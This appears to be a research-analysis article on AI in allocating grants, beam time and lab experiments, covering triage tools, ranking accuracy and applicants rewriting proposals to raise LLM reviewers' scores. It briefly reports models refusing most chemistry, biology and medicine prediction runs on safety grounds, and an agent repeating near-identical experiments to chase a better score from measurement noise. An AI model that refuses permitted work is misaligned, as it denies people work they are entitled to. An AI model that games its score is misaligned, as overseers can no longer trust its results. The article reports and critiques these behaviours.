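A proposal with a strength of 3 has a 75% chance of beating one with a strength of 1. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 6 and 2 give the same 75%. A computer starts with equal strengths and adjusts them until each proposal's predicted number of wins matches its actual number, counting a tie as half a win. If every proposal meets every other once, the final order is the same as ranking them by wins. The model is more useful when a facility makes only some of the comparisons, because beating a strong proposal then counts for more than beating a weak one, as in Elo ratings.

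Comparing every pair among 50 proposals takes 1,225 comparisons. Ding and colleagues put the cost of one AI comparison at $0.0046, so ranking all 50 would cost about $6. They estimate that a human review costs $54.90, assuming it takes an hour, so three reviews for each of the 50 proposals would cost about $8,200. The AI figure doesn't include the cost of staff time spent checking the results.

The AI's rankings agreed with the experts' much better than LLM scores did in the UKRI study. Spearman's rho ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 across cycles and was typically around 0.6. At 0.6, the AI and the experts would put a random pair of proposals in the same order about 71% of the time. Much of the variation between cycles could be chance, because with 40 proposals per cycle, a true value of 0.6 would usually produce results between about 0.35 and 0.77.

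Ding and colleagues broke ties in a way that makes the agreement look better than it was. They used the human scores to break ties in the AI's ranking, and the AI's results to break ties in the human ranking. Suppose the experts' scores put 50 proposals into five tied groups of ten. Even if the AI had ranked the proposals at random, using its order to break those ties would produce a rho of about 0.18. If ties were that common, this method could explain most of the agreement in the worst cycles, but not a typical value of 0.6.

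Ding and colleagues also report that rho rose to at least 0.5 after they removed the 10% of proposals on which the AI and the experts disagreed most. Removing disagreements always raises agreement, so the increase adds no evidence that the AI is accurate. They sensibly suggest sending those proposals back to the review committee for another look.

### Did either ranking predict publications?

Ding and colleagues then checked which accepted proposals had led to papers. They converted each proposal's rank to a number R, from 0 for the top of the list to 1 for the bottom, and calculated

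publication metric = sum of (1 − R) × papers / total papers

The metric would be 1 if every paper came from the top-ranked proposal and 0 if every paper came from the bottom-ranked one. On one beamline, the AI's ranking averaged 0.481 and the experts' 0.474. On another, the averages were 0.542 and 0.514, respectively. Ding and colleagues conclude that the AI was no worse than human reviewers at finding proposals likely to lead to publications.

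A random ranking would score about 0.5, because the values of R are spread evenly between 0 and 1. On the first beamline, both rankings did slightly worse than that. On the second, the AI's score of 0.542 is less than two standard errors above 0.5, even if all 20 cycles went into the average. So the data give no good evidence that either ranking predicted publications. Ding and colleagues also saw no clear difference in rank between proposals that led to many papers and those that led to none.

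The 0.5 benchmark assumes that the ranks covered only accepted proposals, as the description of the analysis suggests. If the ranks also covered rejected proposals, the accepted ones would be near the top of the experts' list, so the benchmark for the experts would be higher and their 0.474 would look worse.

The analysis covers only accepted proposals, and this range restriction could make either ranking look less useful than it is. It probably hurt the experts' ranking more, because the facility had already used that ranking to remove the proposals they liked least. Ding and colleagues had expected the comparison to favour the experts, whose scores had decided who got beam time. The number of papers is also a crude measure of an experiment's worth.

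Using the same technology to find duplicate proposals is less risky. Ding and colleagues used an AI model to turn each proposal into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then looked for proposals with similar lists. The closest match between two cycles was a proposal and its revised resubmission, and the closest match within one of the cycles was a pair of proposals on the same topic from different teams. Staff can check each match by reading two short documents.

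### Telescope time

Telescopes face even more demand. The James Webb Space Telescope received 2,930 proposals for its fifth annual round, a record for a major observatory according to STScI's *JWST Cycle 5 Proposal Selection*. The 2,568 valid proposals in the main category asked for 99,782 hours, or more than 11 years of continuous observing. At Oak Ridge's prices, an LLM could compare every pair of the 2,855 valid proposals for about $19,000. The obstacle is the lack of evidence that it would choose well.

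Early tests were discouraging. In *What is the Role of Large Language Models* (2024), researchers asked ChatGPT-4 to grade past proposals to the European Southern Observatory. It gave them all 1.5 on a scale from 1 (outstanding) to 5 (unsuitable), and when asked to rank them, it reordered them at random. The test used only five proposals and a model that is now long out of date.

Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *AstroReview*, ran a much larger test on 13,411 summaries of accepted proposals for the Hubble Space Telescope. Most observatories don't publish rejected proposals, so the researchers made substitutes by deleting sentences from the accepted summaries, shuffling the rest and replacing details such as dates and instrument names with vague phrases. Their system, built on the open-weight model Qwen 2.5 72B, accepted 87% of the originals, the figure they emphasise, but also 53% of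 the damaged versions.

A simpler version with a single AI reviewer accepted 80% of the originals and 42% of the damaged versions. It was right 69% of the time, compared with 67% for the full system, which added a second reviewer, a summary of their reviews and a check for errors. The extra steps made the system more lenient but no more accurate. When the same LLM revised proposals in response to its own reviews, the share it accepted rose from about 33% to 99% after one round. The LLM could satisfy its own criteria, but an astronomer might not have thought the proposals were any better.

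A merit ranking also doesn't show how much telescope time a proposal would use, though the time requested can affect the ranking. At ALMA, Carpenter and Corvillón found that requests for 40 to 50 hours ranked higher under distributed review than under panels, while requests for less than 10 hours ranked lower. A facility that tries an AI allocator should look for similar shifts, because one 50-hour project takes as much time as ten five-hour projects.

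### Laboratories that choose their own experiments

In a self-driving laboratory, robots carry out experiments and software decides what to try next. The software usually relies on Bayesian optimisation. It uses the results so far to build a statistical model, which predicts the outcome of each untried experiment and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. A rule then uses both numbers to choose the next experiment. One common rule is to pick the experiment with the highest expected improvement:

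expected improvement = average of max(result − best so far, 0)

The average weights each possible result by its probability under the model. A result below the current best counts as zero rather than as a loss, because the laboratory can go back to its best recipe.

Suppose the best yield of a chemical reaction so far is 60%, and the model makes these predictions for two new recipes:

| Recipe | Predicted yield | Standard deviation | Chance of beating 60% | Expected improvement |
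|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 62% | 1 point | 98% | 2.0 points |
| B | 58% | 8 points | 40% | 2.3 points |

The rule picks B. B will probably do worse than the current best, but if it does better, it may do much better. If B yields only 57%, the model predicts with more certainty that recipes like B are poor, and A becomes the better choice for the next experiment.

Qin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Physical Testbed for Self-Driving Laboratories*, compared the expected-improvement rule with an LLM agent running Claude Opus 5. A robot mixed red, yellow and blue dyes with water to match the way a target mixture absorbed light. Each method could try up to 48 mixtures for each of three targets. Expected improvement matched two targets, after 21 and 34 mixtures, and did not match the third. The agent matched all three, after 10, 23 and 11 mixtures.

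This result favours the agent, but the two methods started differently. The first 12 mixtures in each expected-improvement run were random, so the agent had already matched two of its targets by the time the rule would have made its first choice. Each method also had only one run per target, so luck could have had a large effect.

The agent also wasted experiments. After matching a target about as closely as the instrument could measure, it kept trying nearly identical mixtures to get a better score from random measurement error. In the third run, its best score came on the 15th mixture, and none of the other 33 beat it. This hardly matters with food colouring, but on a busy beamline it would use up time that other teams need.

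An LLM can also set up and supervise the search while Bayesian optimisation picks the individual experiments. *La Agente Óptima* (2026) reports that such a system raised the yield of a chemical process from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments over five days. In a separate test, the system identified and corrected a measurement failure partway through. Researchers need to run another method from the same starting point to know how much of such an improvement is due to the software.

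Many studies of AI-chosen experiments don't compare the software with another way of choosing them. Adesiji, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Self-Driving Labs*, found such a comparison in only 40% of the 111 articles they checked. In the studies that reported a speedup, the alternative typically needed six times as many experiments as the software to reach a given result, though the ratio ranged from 1.3 to 100. The alternative was usually random sampling, which is easier to beat than a skilled chemist. Laboratories may also be less likely to publish comparisons in which their system does poorly.

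One study covered by Adesiji and colleagues compared Bayesian optimisation with 50 skilled chemists on the same reaction, using data from experiments already completed. The chemists' yields were 15% higher over the first five experiments, probably because they could draw on their knowledge of chemistry and the software started with none. The software had overtaken them by the 15th experiment, and within 50 experiments it found the best conditions, which none of the chemists did.

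### Why these choices are easier to check

That comparison was possible because someone had already measured the reaction under many different conditions. Researchers can replay a search through such a table as often as they like to see how different choices would have turned out. In another example, they used measurements of 2,121 catalysts to show that software could find the best ones with up to 20 times fewer experiments than random sampling. Grant funders can't replay their decisions this way because they have no such table for the projects they reject.

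Laboratories can also run new comparisons quickly. Suppose 30% of randomly chosen experiments succeed and 40% of those chosen by software do. Researchers would need about 350 experiments of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At the 4.5 minutes per experiment that Qin and colleagues report, all 700 would take a little over two days. A funder that made 40 awards a year, half by each method, would need almost 18 years to make 700 awards, and would then have to wait for the results.

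However, the software in these laboratories has an easier task than a facility's reviewers. A person has already chosen the question and a number that measures success, so the software only has to find good settings. A beamline's reviewers have to decide whether a battery experiment deserves time more than a protein study, and they have no common measure for comparing the two.

### Can LLMs predict the results?

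An AI system that could predict results would help a facility avoid experiments that were almost certain to fail or to show what everyone expected. In *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?*, Bansal, Pareja and colleagues (2026) tested five leading LLMs on 269 proposed changes to machine learning programs. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, was right 82% of the time about whether a change would help or hurt, and its predictions had an R² of 0.49, where 1 would be a perfect match with the results.

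Bansal and colleagues calculate that if a laboratory ran only the idea Opus ranked highest, its improvement over the average idea would be, on average, about 70% (the square root of 0.49) of what the best idea would give. The benefit may be smaller in practice because the researchers had asked for half of the ideas to make the program worse, and good ideas are easier to tell from bad ones than from other good ones. Accuracy also varied by task, with Opus's R² ranging from 0.94 for detecting abusive comments to 0.39 for identifying dog breeds. All five models underestimated large changes, so a laboratory that weighed predicted benefits against costs might pass over its best ideas.

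*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) reports that small models trained on past results can beat leading general models at picking the better of two research ideas. Ding and colleagues suggest that a model could learn from past proposals at Oak Ridge which ones are likely to lead to papers. But the facility has results only for proposals that its reviewers accepted.

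Predictions in the natural sciences are harder to rely on. In *SciPredict* (2026), human experts were right about 80% of the time when they considered a result predictable, but only 5% of the time when they thought someone would have to run the experiment. The LLMs in the study were far worse at judging which results they could predict. This is a serious weakness in an AI allocator, because an experiment is often most worth running when nobody can predict its result.

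*Science Prediction Universe* (2026) tests AI systems on experiments whose results stay hidden until the system has committed to a prediction, so it cannot look up the answer. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 refused on safety grounds in most of their runs, mainly in chemistry, biology and medicine. A facility that relied on either model might get no score for some of its proposals in these fields.

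### Computing time in AI research

In AI research, the scarce resource is often time on specialised chips. *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026) studies whether research agents could use predicted results to decide which experiments should get this time. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how efficiently AI models use chip time when they design a whole series of experiments. They set eight research problems and allowed 40 hours on one chip for each attempt. The tested model chose the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate AI agent wrote the code. At least two human experts attempted each problem under the same conditions.

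Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert on each problem (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), so it could reach the same score in less than half the computing time. An attempt by Opus cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025.

These models had a reliable score to guide them, which researchers often lack. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scores on four of the problems, the efficiency of an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54. The drop could be due to chance, and the comparison with the experts was unfair to the model because they had been able to see their scores.

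The best experts also handled random variation better. They first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same experiment, and later ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment, so it could mistake luck for progress. The study gave every participant a problem to solve, so it did not test how well they decide which problems are worth solving, which an AI company has to do when it divides its chips between teams.

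### Ideas that looked better on paper

Most proposals describe months of work whose results can't be scored quickly. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) tested how well experts can judge such ideas in advance. They randomly assigned each of 43 researchers an idea to carry out, written by either a human expert or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. All the ideas were for better ways to prompt language models, and each took about 100 hours to carry out. Expert reviewers scored the ideas beforehand and the finished projects afterwards, without knowing which had come from AI. The table shows average scores on a scale from 1 to 10.

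| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Human ideas, overall | 4.6 | 4.0 |
| AI ideas, overall | 5.4 | 3.4 |
| Human ideas, effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 |
| AI ideas, effectiveness | 6.0 | 4.1 |

The AI ideas lost significantly more than the human ones, but the final difference between the two groups could be due to chance. Claude 3.5 Sonnet dates from 2024, and newer models may produce better ideas.

For funders, the most important result is that the expert reviewers showed little ability to tell which ideas would turn out well, even though the projects were short and in their own field. The correlation between their overall scores before and after the work was 0.16 for human ideas and −0.09 for AI ideas. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate correlation, especially for the human ideas, where it could be as high as 0.57.

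Some ideas had scored well because of plans that proved impractical. One reviewer thought an AI idea could make a major contribution because it included a study with native speakers of several languages. The researcher who carried it out replaced the speakers with an LLM to save time and money, and a later reviewer criticised the project for lacking human evaluation. Six of the 24 AI ideas lost a planned human study in this way, but the AI ideas' scores still fell significantly more than those of the human ideas when Si and colleagues left those six out. A more common problem was that, when scoring the ideas, reviewers had assumed the methods would work.

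## What happened when funders let AI reject applications?

Reviewers may agree on which proposals are hopeless even when they can't predict which good ideas will succeed, and triage only requires identifying the hopeless ones. Funders who let AI reject applications therefore use it at the start of the process. The danger is a false negative, where the software rejects a good proposal. Nobody reviews that proposal in full, so the funder usually never learns of the mistake.

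### Three models that have to agree

The best-documented scheme belongs to the la Caixa Foundation in Barcelona. Its main biomedical programme offers three-year grants of up to €1 million, and about one applicant in 20 wins. Around 200 outside reviewers score the proposals from 1 to 8, and about 80 proposals go on to interviews. The foundation built a screening tool partly because reviewers said they were often sent immature proposals. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* (Carbonell Cortés, Parra-Rojas and colleagues, 2024) describes how the tool works. Its authors all work for the foundation or its contractors.

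The tool combines three small language models designed for biomedical text. The team trained them on the full text of proposals from earlier calls and the reviewers' scores. The models sort new proposals into three classes. In 2023 the bottom class covered scores below 5.54 and the top class covered scores above 6.19, so the middle class was only 0.65 points wide. The tool flags a proposal only if all three models separately put it in the bottom class.

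Two people who have served on the programme's selection committees then read each flagged proposal, much more quickly than a full reviewer would. If either has a reasonable doubt about rejecting it, the proposal goes to peer review like any other.

| Round | Applications | Flagged by AI | Restored by people | Removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 (trial) | 546 | 116 | 30 | 86, on paper only |
| 2023 | 493 | 98 | 35 | 63 |
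| 2025 | 714 | 122 | 46 | 76 |

The 2025 figures come from Briefly's *When AI rejects your grant proposal*, an extract from a report in *Nature*. The readers restored about a quarter of the flagged proposals in the trial and more than a third in each of the later rounds, so they did not simply approve the software's list.

### Did the tool reject any winners?

Of the 638 proposals that went to peer review in 2025, 34 won grants. If la Caixa had picked the 76 rejected proposals at random, they would have included about four winners (76 × 34/638). Nobody would have noticed the loss, because the foundation would have given the money to other good proposals. So a live round with no known mistakes is very weak evidence that the tool works.

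The 2022 trial is much better evidence because the flags had no effect and every proposal went through the normal process. One of the 116 flagged proposals won a grant. At a success rate of 5%, 116 randomly chosen proposals would have included about six winners, with only about a 1% chance of one or none. The tool was clearly good at finding proposals that la Caixa's own process would reject.

The results for the restored proposals support this. People restored 65 proposals over the 2022 and 2023 rounds, and one reached the interviews, whereas about 11 of 65 typical proposals would have. The 65 restored proposals were the flagged ones that had looked best to human readers.

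La Caixa might be able to reject more proposals without losing many that its reviewers would choose. In the trial, two of the three models put 160 proposals in the bottom class, and at least one model did so for 216. In 2023, only one of the proposals that one or two models flagged reached the interviews, and it didn't win.

The human check did less well in the trial. The readers restored 30 proposals, all of which failed before the interviews, and confirmed the removal of the only flagged proposal that went on to win. They also discarded a future winner from among 13 unflagged proposals that the foundation had given them. Both winners were unlike the projects that la Caixa normally funds, and peer reviewers were divided over the flagged one because some thought its impact would be too local. Readers chosen because they know what usually wins may be unlikely to save an unusual proposal. Knowing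 that software had flagged a proposal may also have influenced them.

All these results measure agreement with la Caixa's selection process, which is itself noisy. In the 2020 round, proposals moved by an average of 3.8 places out of 12 between the written reviews and the interviews.

The tool could also become harder to test over time. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues retrain the models every year, but the removed proposals have no review scores. The team expects to treat them as more examples of the bottom class. If one of them was a good proposal, the models would learn to reject others like it. The team relies on human experts to keep the training data sound, but two people will already have agreed to each of these rejections.

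### How much work it saved

The savings are modest. Under the rules for the 2026 call, three or four reviewers assess each proposal. If that was also true in 2025, removing 76 proposals saved between 228 and 304 full reviews, or little more than one for each of the 200 reviewers, but people had to make 244 quick checks. The whole selection process costs about 3% of what the programme awards, so reviewing 11% fewer proposals can save at most about 0.3% of the amount awarded.

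At a workshop after the trial, many of the readers doubted that a programme of this size needed the tool. Some suggested drawing lots among the proposals that passed the initial screening. The foundation replied that about 30% of the proposals reaching peer review were still immature, so a draw could fund poor projects. It also hoped that larger programmes could use the tool. Extending it may be difficult, because la Caixa couldn't do so even for its own innovation programme, which had too few past proposals and had changed its format and criteria too often.

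Rejected applicants can't do much about the result. The tool can estimate which sections of a proposal lowered its score by repeating the prediction with one section left out. In one example, the score rose when the team removed the section on ethical and social issues. This could show an applicant which section was the problem, but not what was wrong with it. Carbonell Cortés and colleagues considered the lack of an appeal their main concern and recommended creating one. In its guidelines for the 2026 call, the "la Caixa" Foundation still doesn't let applicants appeal if it dismisses their proposals at the eligibility stage.

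### A filter that rejected too much

La Caixa's tool rejects a proposal only if all three models agree, which makes rejection less likely. The LLM in the Indian study by Nagarajappa and colleagues had strict rules for excluding proposals and tended to reject more readily. The table compares the choices made by that LLM and the keyword search with those of the committee, which sent 323 of the 959 proposals to peer review.

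| | LLM | Keyword search |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals rejected | 715 | 589 |
| Rejected, but passed by the committee | 175 | 68 |
| Kept, but rejected by the committee | 96 | 115 |

The LLM agreed with the committee on 72% of proposals, but a program that rejected everything would have agreed on 66%. Compared with the keyword search, the LLM would have screened out 19 more unsuitable proposals, but also 107 more that the committee wanted reviewers to see.

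Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that these two kinds of error shouldn't count equally. Reviewers can still turn down an unsuitable proposal that gets through, though this takes some of their time, but a proposal rejected at this stage isn't considered again. The researchers therefore judge a filter mainly by its recall, the share of suitable proposals that it keeps. Recall is a better guide than overall accuracy, but it can't be the only test, since a filter that rejects nothing has perfect recall and saves no work.

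Requiring the LLM and the keyword search to agree on each rejection would have helped here too. They agreed on 495 rejections, so a funder would still have removed just over half of the proposals. It would have lost at most 21% of the suitable ones (68 of 323), compared with 54% using the LLM alone, because the keyword search wrongly rejected no more than 68.

The software used each proposal's stated objectives to judge whether the proposal fitted the call, which favoured policy research over technology. The test therefore provides little evidence of how well an LLM can spot bad science. The proposals the committee chose still had to pass peer review, so many of the 175 would probably have failed later. The keywords were chosen for this one call and might work less well for another. Nagarajappa and colleagues don't name the LLM, and a newer one might do much better.

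### The arithmetic of triage

The number of good proposals that a filter loses depends on how closely its scores track quality and on how many proposals it rejects. Suppose that quality and the AI's scores both follow bell curves, each with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and that the correlation between them is ρ. A proposal of quality x then scores below a cutoff t with probability

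Φ((t − ρx) / √(1 − ρ²))

where Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below z.

Gemma 3 27B was the best of the LLMs tested on UKRI proposals, with a ρ of 0.26 when quality is measured by the reviewers' average score. Proposals in the best tenth are on average about 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If a funder rejects the bottom half, t is 0, and by the formula Gemma would reject Φ(−0.455/0.966) = Φ(−0.47), or about 32%, of the best tenth before any reviewer saw them.

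The table shows what share of the best tenth of applications each filter would reject. The last two rows use the correlations corrected for noise in the reviewers' averages, so the best tenth there means the applications that would have the highest average scores from an unlimited number of reviewers.

| Filter | Correlation | Rejecting the bottom tenth | Rejecting the bottom quarter | Rejecting the bottom half |
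|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw | 0 | 10% | 25% | 50% |
| Gemma, uncorrected | 0.26 | 4% | 12% | 32% |
| Gemma, corrected | 0.37 | 2% | 8% | 25% |
| One human reviewer, corrected | 0.49 | 1% | 4% | 17% |

As AI rejects a larger share of proposals, the number of good proposals lost rises faster than the number of reviews saved. For example, suppose a call receives 200 proposals, assigns three reviewers to each and has money for 20. Based on the uncorrected figure, rejecting the bottom tenth would save 60 reviews and lose an average of 0.7 of the 20 best proposals. Rejecting the bottom half would save 300 reviews, five times as many, but lose an average of 6.4 of the best proposals, about nine times as many.

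The funder's loss is smaller than it looks from these numbers, because good proposals just below the funding line replace the ones it lost. If reviewers then choose the best 20 of the remaining 100, the average quality of the funded projects falls by 0.18 standard deviations, from 1.75 to 1.58. About six applicants who would otherwise have won still miss out. If half the proposals were rejected at random, average quality would fall to 1.40. If the funder rejects only the bottom tenth, it falls by about 0.02.

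This model assumes that the AI judges good and bad proposals equally well. If it is better at recognising the worst ones, as human reviewers seem to be, a small cull would lose less than the model estimates. Thelwall and colleagues suggest using LLM scores to help identify the weakest proposals for quick rejection, and the arithmetic supports this if the cull is small. La Caixa's trial provides a rough check. With a correlation of 0.26, its tool would have flagged about two of the eventual winners, and it actually flagged one. La Caixa's models were trained on the programme's past scores, so they may well be more accurate than a general LLM, but one lost winner is too little evidence to tell.

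### CRANE rejects half

CRANE is a British cybersecurity research network led by Oxford's computer science department. ITPro's *New research network launched to bolster UK's cybersecurity* reports that it has £6 million from the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council, part of UKRI. In June 2026, CRANE invited its members to apply for a share of about £580,000 for pilot projects of up to nine months. That was enough for 11 grants at the £50,000 maximum, or more if the grants were smaller.

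CRANE (2026) told applicants in the call document, "We may use AI tools in initial assessment of proposals". It added that reviewers would be accountable for their reviews and that a panel would decide the final ranking. Most applicants probably took this to mean that software might help people assess their proposals. On 25 September, Times Higher Education reported that AI had rejected half of the proposals before anyone read them.

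Having accountable reviewers didn't protect the proposals that AI rejected, because no person reviewed them. CRANE could still argue that it had kept to its wording, since people reviewed and ranked the proposals that survived. But CRANE didn't warn in the document that AI could reject proposals on its own, or say how many AI might reject and how an applicant could challenge the result. It did list methods to "maintain meaningful human control" when people and AI work together among the research topics it wanted to fund.

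It is hard to see why CRANE needed to go so much further than UKRI, which was leaving triage to its staff and testing AI only on old applications. CRANE let each member lead only one proposal and limited the main text to 4,000 words, which takes about 20 minutes to read. Even if the AI had rejected 100 proposals, two people could each have read all of them in about 33 hours, the same kind of check that la Caixa uses. That check missed a winner in la Caixa's trial, but it would at least have ensured that a person read every proposal.

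CRANE also rejected a far larger share of applicants than la Caixa, which removed 11% in 2025. If CRANE's tool was about as accurate as Gemma, it would have rejected between a quarter and a third of the top 10% of proposals. The tool may have been more accurate, but even a single human reviewer would have rejected about a sixth of them.

CRANE had planned to announce the results by 11 September, for projects that would start between October and December and finish by June 2027. Times Higher Education reported on 5 October that CRANE had promised a second review after the backlash. That review takes time from the schedule, so the AI triage probably delayed the awards it was supposed to speed up. In early December, CRANE's *Calls and Funding* page listed the call as closed and mentioned neither the new review nor any awards.

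The second review could also show what the AI got wrong, as long as the new reviewers don't know which proposals it rejected. CRANE would only need to count how many of the eventual winners came from the rejected half. But with only 12 awards, the result would be imprecise. A tool that rejected proposals at random would have rejected six of the winners on average, and one as accurate as Gemma about four. That difference could easily arise by chance.

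## What happens when applicants write for the machine?

Researchers have mostly tested AI allocators on proposals written for human readers. Applicants who know that software will score their work have a reason to write for the software, which may make its scores less accurate. This is an example of Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure tends to stop reflecting what it was meant to measure once people make it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart described the problem in 1975.

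### Four forms of Goodhart's law

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen.

No score is a perfect guide to quality, so a funder that picks the highest-scoring proposals also picks some that the AI happened to overrate. This effect, called regressional Goodhart, occurs even when applicants are honest.

In extremal Goodhart, a score that works for ordinary proposals fails for unusual ones. Suppose that in past calls, proposals with more detailed work plans tended to be better. An AI allocator that learned this might give its highest scores to plans too detailed for any team to follow.

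Causal Goodhart results from the funder's own actions. Suppose careful teams tend to write long data-management plans. If the funder issues a template that lengthens everyone's plan, scores will rise without any team becoming more careful. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes the same problem in AI training, where rewarding features such as length can produce longer answers that are no better.

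Adversarial Goodhart involves someone whose goals differ from the funder's. The funder wants good research, but an applicant who wants a grant may test drafts on an LLM and keep whatever wording scores best.

### What polish could cost a funder

In Manheim and Garrabrant's model of regressional Goodhart, a proposal's score is its quality plus random noise. If both follow bell curves, the proposals a funder selects have

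average quality = correlation × average score

where both averages are in standard deviations above the mean. The top-scoring 5% of proposals have an average score of 2.06. Gemma 3 27B's scores for UKRI proposals had a correlation of 0.26 with the reviewers' average scores. If those averages are the measure of quality, Gemma's top 5% would be only 0.26 × 2.06, or about 0.54, standard deviations better than the average proposal. A perfect judge would achieve 2.06.

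Suppose applicants add polish unrelated to quality, some much more than others, and this doubles the variance of the scores. The correlation falls to 0.26/√2, or about 0.18, and the funder's gain from ranking falls by nearly 30%, to about 0.38. If all applicants added the same amount of polish, the ranking wouldn't change, but anyone who stopped polishing would risk a lower rank.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) suggests that regressional Goodhart is the easiest form to deal with, because a funder can use statistics to allow for the noise. In this example, the funder would expect less from high-scoring proposals. Its expectations would be more realistic, but the ranking would stay the same.

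The damage can be worse if errors don't follow a bell curve. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that when a few errors are enormous, quality can fall as scores rise among the top scorers. Suppose 2% of applicants, whose proposals are average, find a trick that guarantees a top score. They take two-fifths of the places in the top 5%, whose average quality falls from 0.54 to about 0.35. A trick that very few people know could therefore do more harm than widespread polishing.

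### Do AI reviewers favour AI writing?

In *LLM-REVal* (2025), a simulation of peer review, LLM reviewers gave higher scores to LLM-written papers than to human-written ones. That alone doesn't prove bias, because the LLM-written papers could have been better. *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) compared human and AI judges of the same stories. The humans found little difference in quality between the AI-written and human-written stories, but the LLM judge strongly preferred the AI-written ones, even though nothing in the text identified the author.

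The preference seems to depend on style. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten LLMs judge sets of story requirements chosen from a shared list, so the sets carried no trace of writing style. The LLMs did not favour their own selections when they didn't know who had made each one. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) reanalysed an earlier experiment and found that LLMs favoured text by other models about as much as their own. An applicant may therefore benefit from using an LLM even without knowing which one the funder uses.

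The evidence from real reviews is weaker. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed over 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from three machine learning conferences. At one of them, ICLR, reviewers who had used an LLM scored human-written papers 0.25 points higher than other reviewers did, and LLM-assisted papers 0.63 points higher. In comparisons of reviews of the same paper, the 0.38-point gap between those figures shrank to 0.10, which could be due to chance. Reviewers who had used an LLM were lenient towards weak papers in general, and LLM-assisted papers were more often weak. This is not very reassuring for funders, since such leniency would reward people for submitting more weak proposals.

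### Higher scores without new research

Baumann, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation*, tested whether authors could raise a paper's score without doing any more research. They gave an LLM 60 conference papers, each with an AI review, and had it rewrite them for about $0.25 a paper. Across 24 combinations of instructions, rewriting models and reviewing models, scores rose by an average of 0.45 points on a scale from 1 to 10. Although GPT models did all the rewriting, scores from a Claude reviewer also rose, usually by less than those from GPT reviewers.

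A gain of this size could matter a great deal in a grant competition, because LLMs tend to give proposals similar scores. It would be equivalent to 0.25 points on UKRI's scale from 1 to 6. In one of the calls that Thelwall and colleagues studied, Gemma's scores had a standard deviation of only 0.29, so 0.25 points would lift an average proposal above about 80% of the others. This comparison is rough because nobody in either study tested rewriting on those proposals.

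In *Review Arcade*, Hatzel, Steindl and Strich (2026) objected that Baumann's instructions might have encouraged substantive changes. They tested 984 papers, using the same LLM to review and edit each paper over ten rounds. When they allowed only cosmetic edits, 36% of papers ended with a higher score and 22% with a lower one. Rescoring the unedited papers produced a higher score for 27% and a lower one for 28%, so the edits had a real but small effect. Instructions based on Baumann's had no significant effect. Allowing the LLM to invent results didn't help more than cosmetic editing, perhaps because the inventions made papers inconsistent or because the LLM tended to avoid fabricating evidence.

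Some of these edits may have made the papers clearer, and a clearer paper arguably deserves a somewhat higher score. Baumann and colleagues reply that the rewriting added no experiments and sometimes added interpretations the findings didn't support. Both points are fair, but a funder wants to know whether a project will work, and clearer writing doesn't make success more likely.

Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*, had Claude Opus 5 write a more confident and a more cautious version of each of 504 papers while keeping the content the same. All six LLM reviewers they tested favoured the confident versions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. It would have accepted 21% of the papers only in their confident form and 3% only in their cautious form.

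Most of this was a penalty for caution. All six reviewers scored the cautious versions below the originals, but only two scored the confident versions significantly above them. The cautious versions were extreme, with about nine times as many hedging words as the originals. Even so, Sonnet's result is a warning for funders choosing AI systems. Its scores for the original papers matched human reviewers' scores better than those reviewers' scores matched one another, but tone affected its scores the most.

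King and Worthington (2026) found in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that AI reviews of articles beat those of well-paid experts on every measure they used. The same caution applies to this result, because an AI system can review ordinary articles very well and still be vulnerable to authors who try to exploit it.

### How AI-written proposals have fared

In a 2025 Elsevier survey of 3,234 researchers, 41% used AI to help draft grant proposals, according to the news site Claw Times. Future Campus' *Research Grant System Teeters on the Cusp of an AI Hellscape* (2026) shows how little work this can take. A researcher gave an OpenAI writing tool the criteria for an Australian grant, some advice on applying, and the title and aim of an application that had failed. About twenty prompts later, the researcher had a draft that seemed good enough to win with a little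 polishing. It was clear and confident, while the researcher's own version had "got bogged down" in doubts about what might go wrong. An LLM reviewer might well have rated the AI draft higher for leaving out those doubts.

The best evidence on success rates comes from *The Rise of Large Language Models and the Direction and Impact*, a Northwestern University study of about 5,700 confidential proposals that two American universities had sent to the National Science Foundation (NSF) and the NIH. Qian, Wen and colleagues (2026) estimated LLM use by comparing the words in each abstract with those in human-written abstracts from 2021 and in LLM rewrites of those 2021 abstracts. Even after LLM use rose sharply from 2023, many abstracts showed almost no sign of it, while in a second group LLMs seemed to have altered around 10–15% of the sentences.

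Qian and colleagues then compared proposals by the same researcher. At the NIH, moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile of LLM use was associated with a success rate about 4 percentage points higher. At the NSF, they found no significant link. Funded NIH projects with higher LLM use also produced about 5% more papers, but not significantly more highly cited ones.

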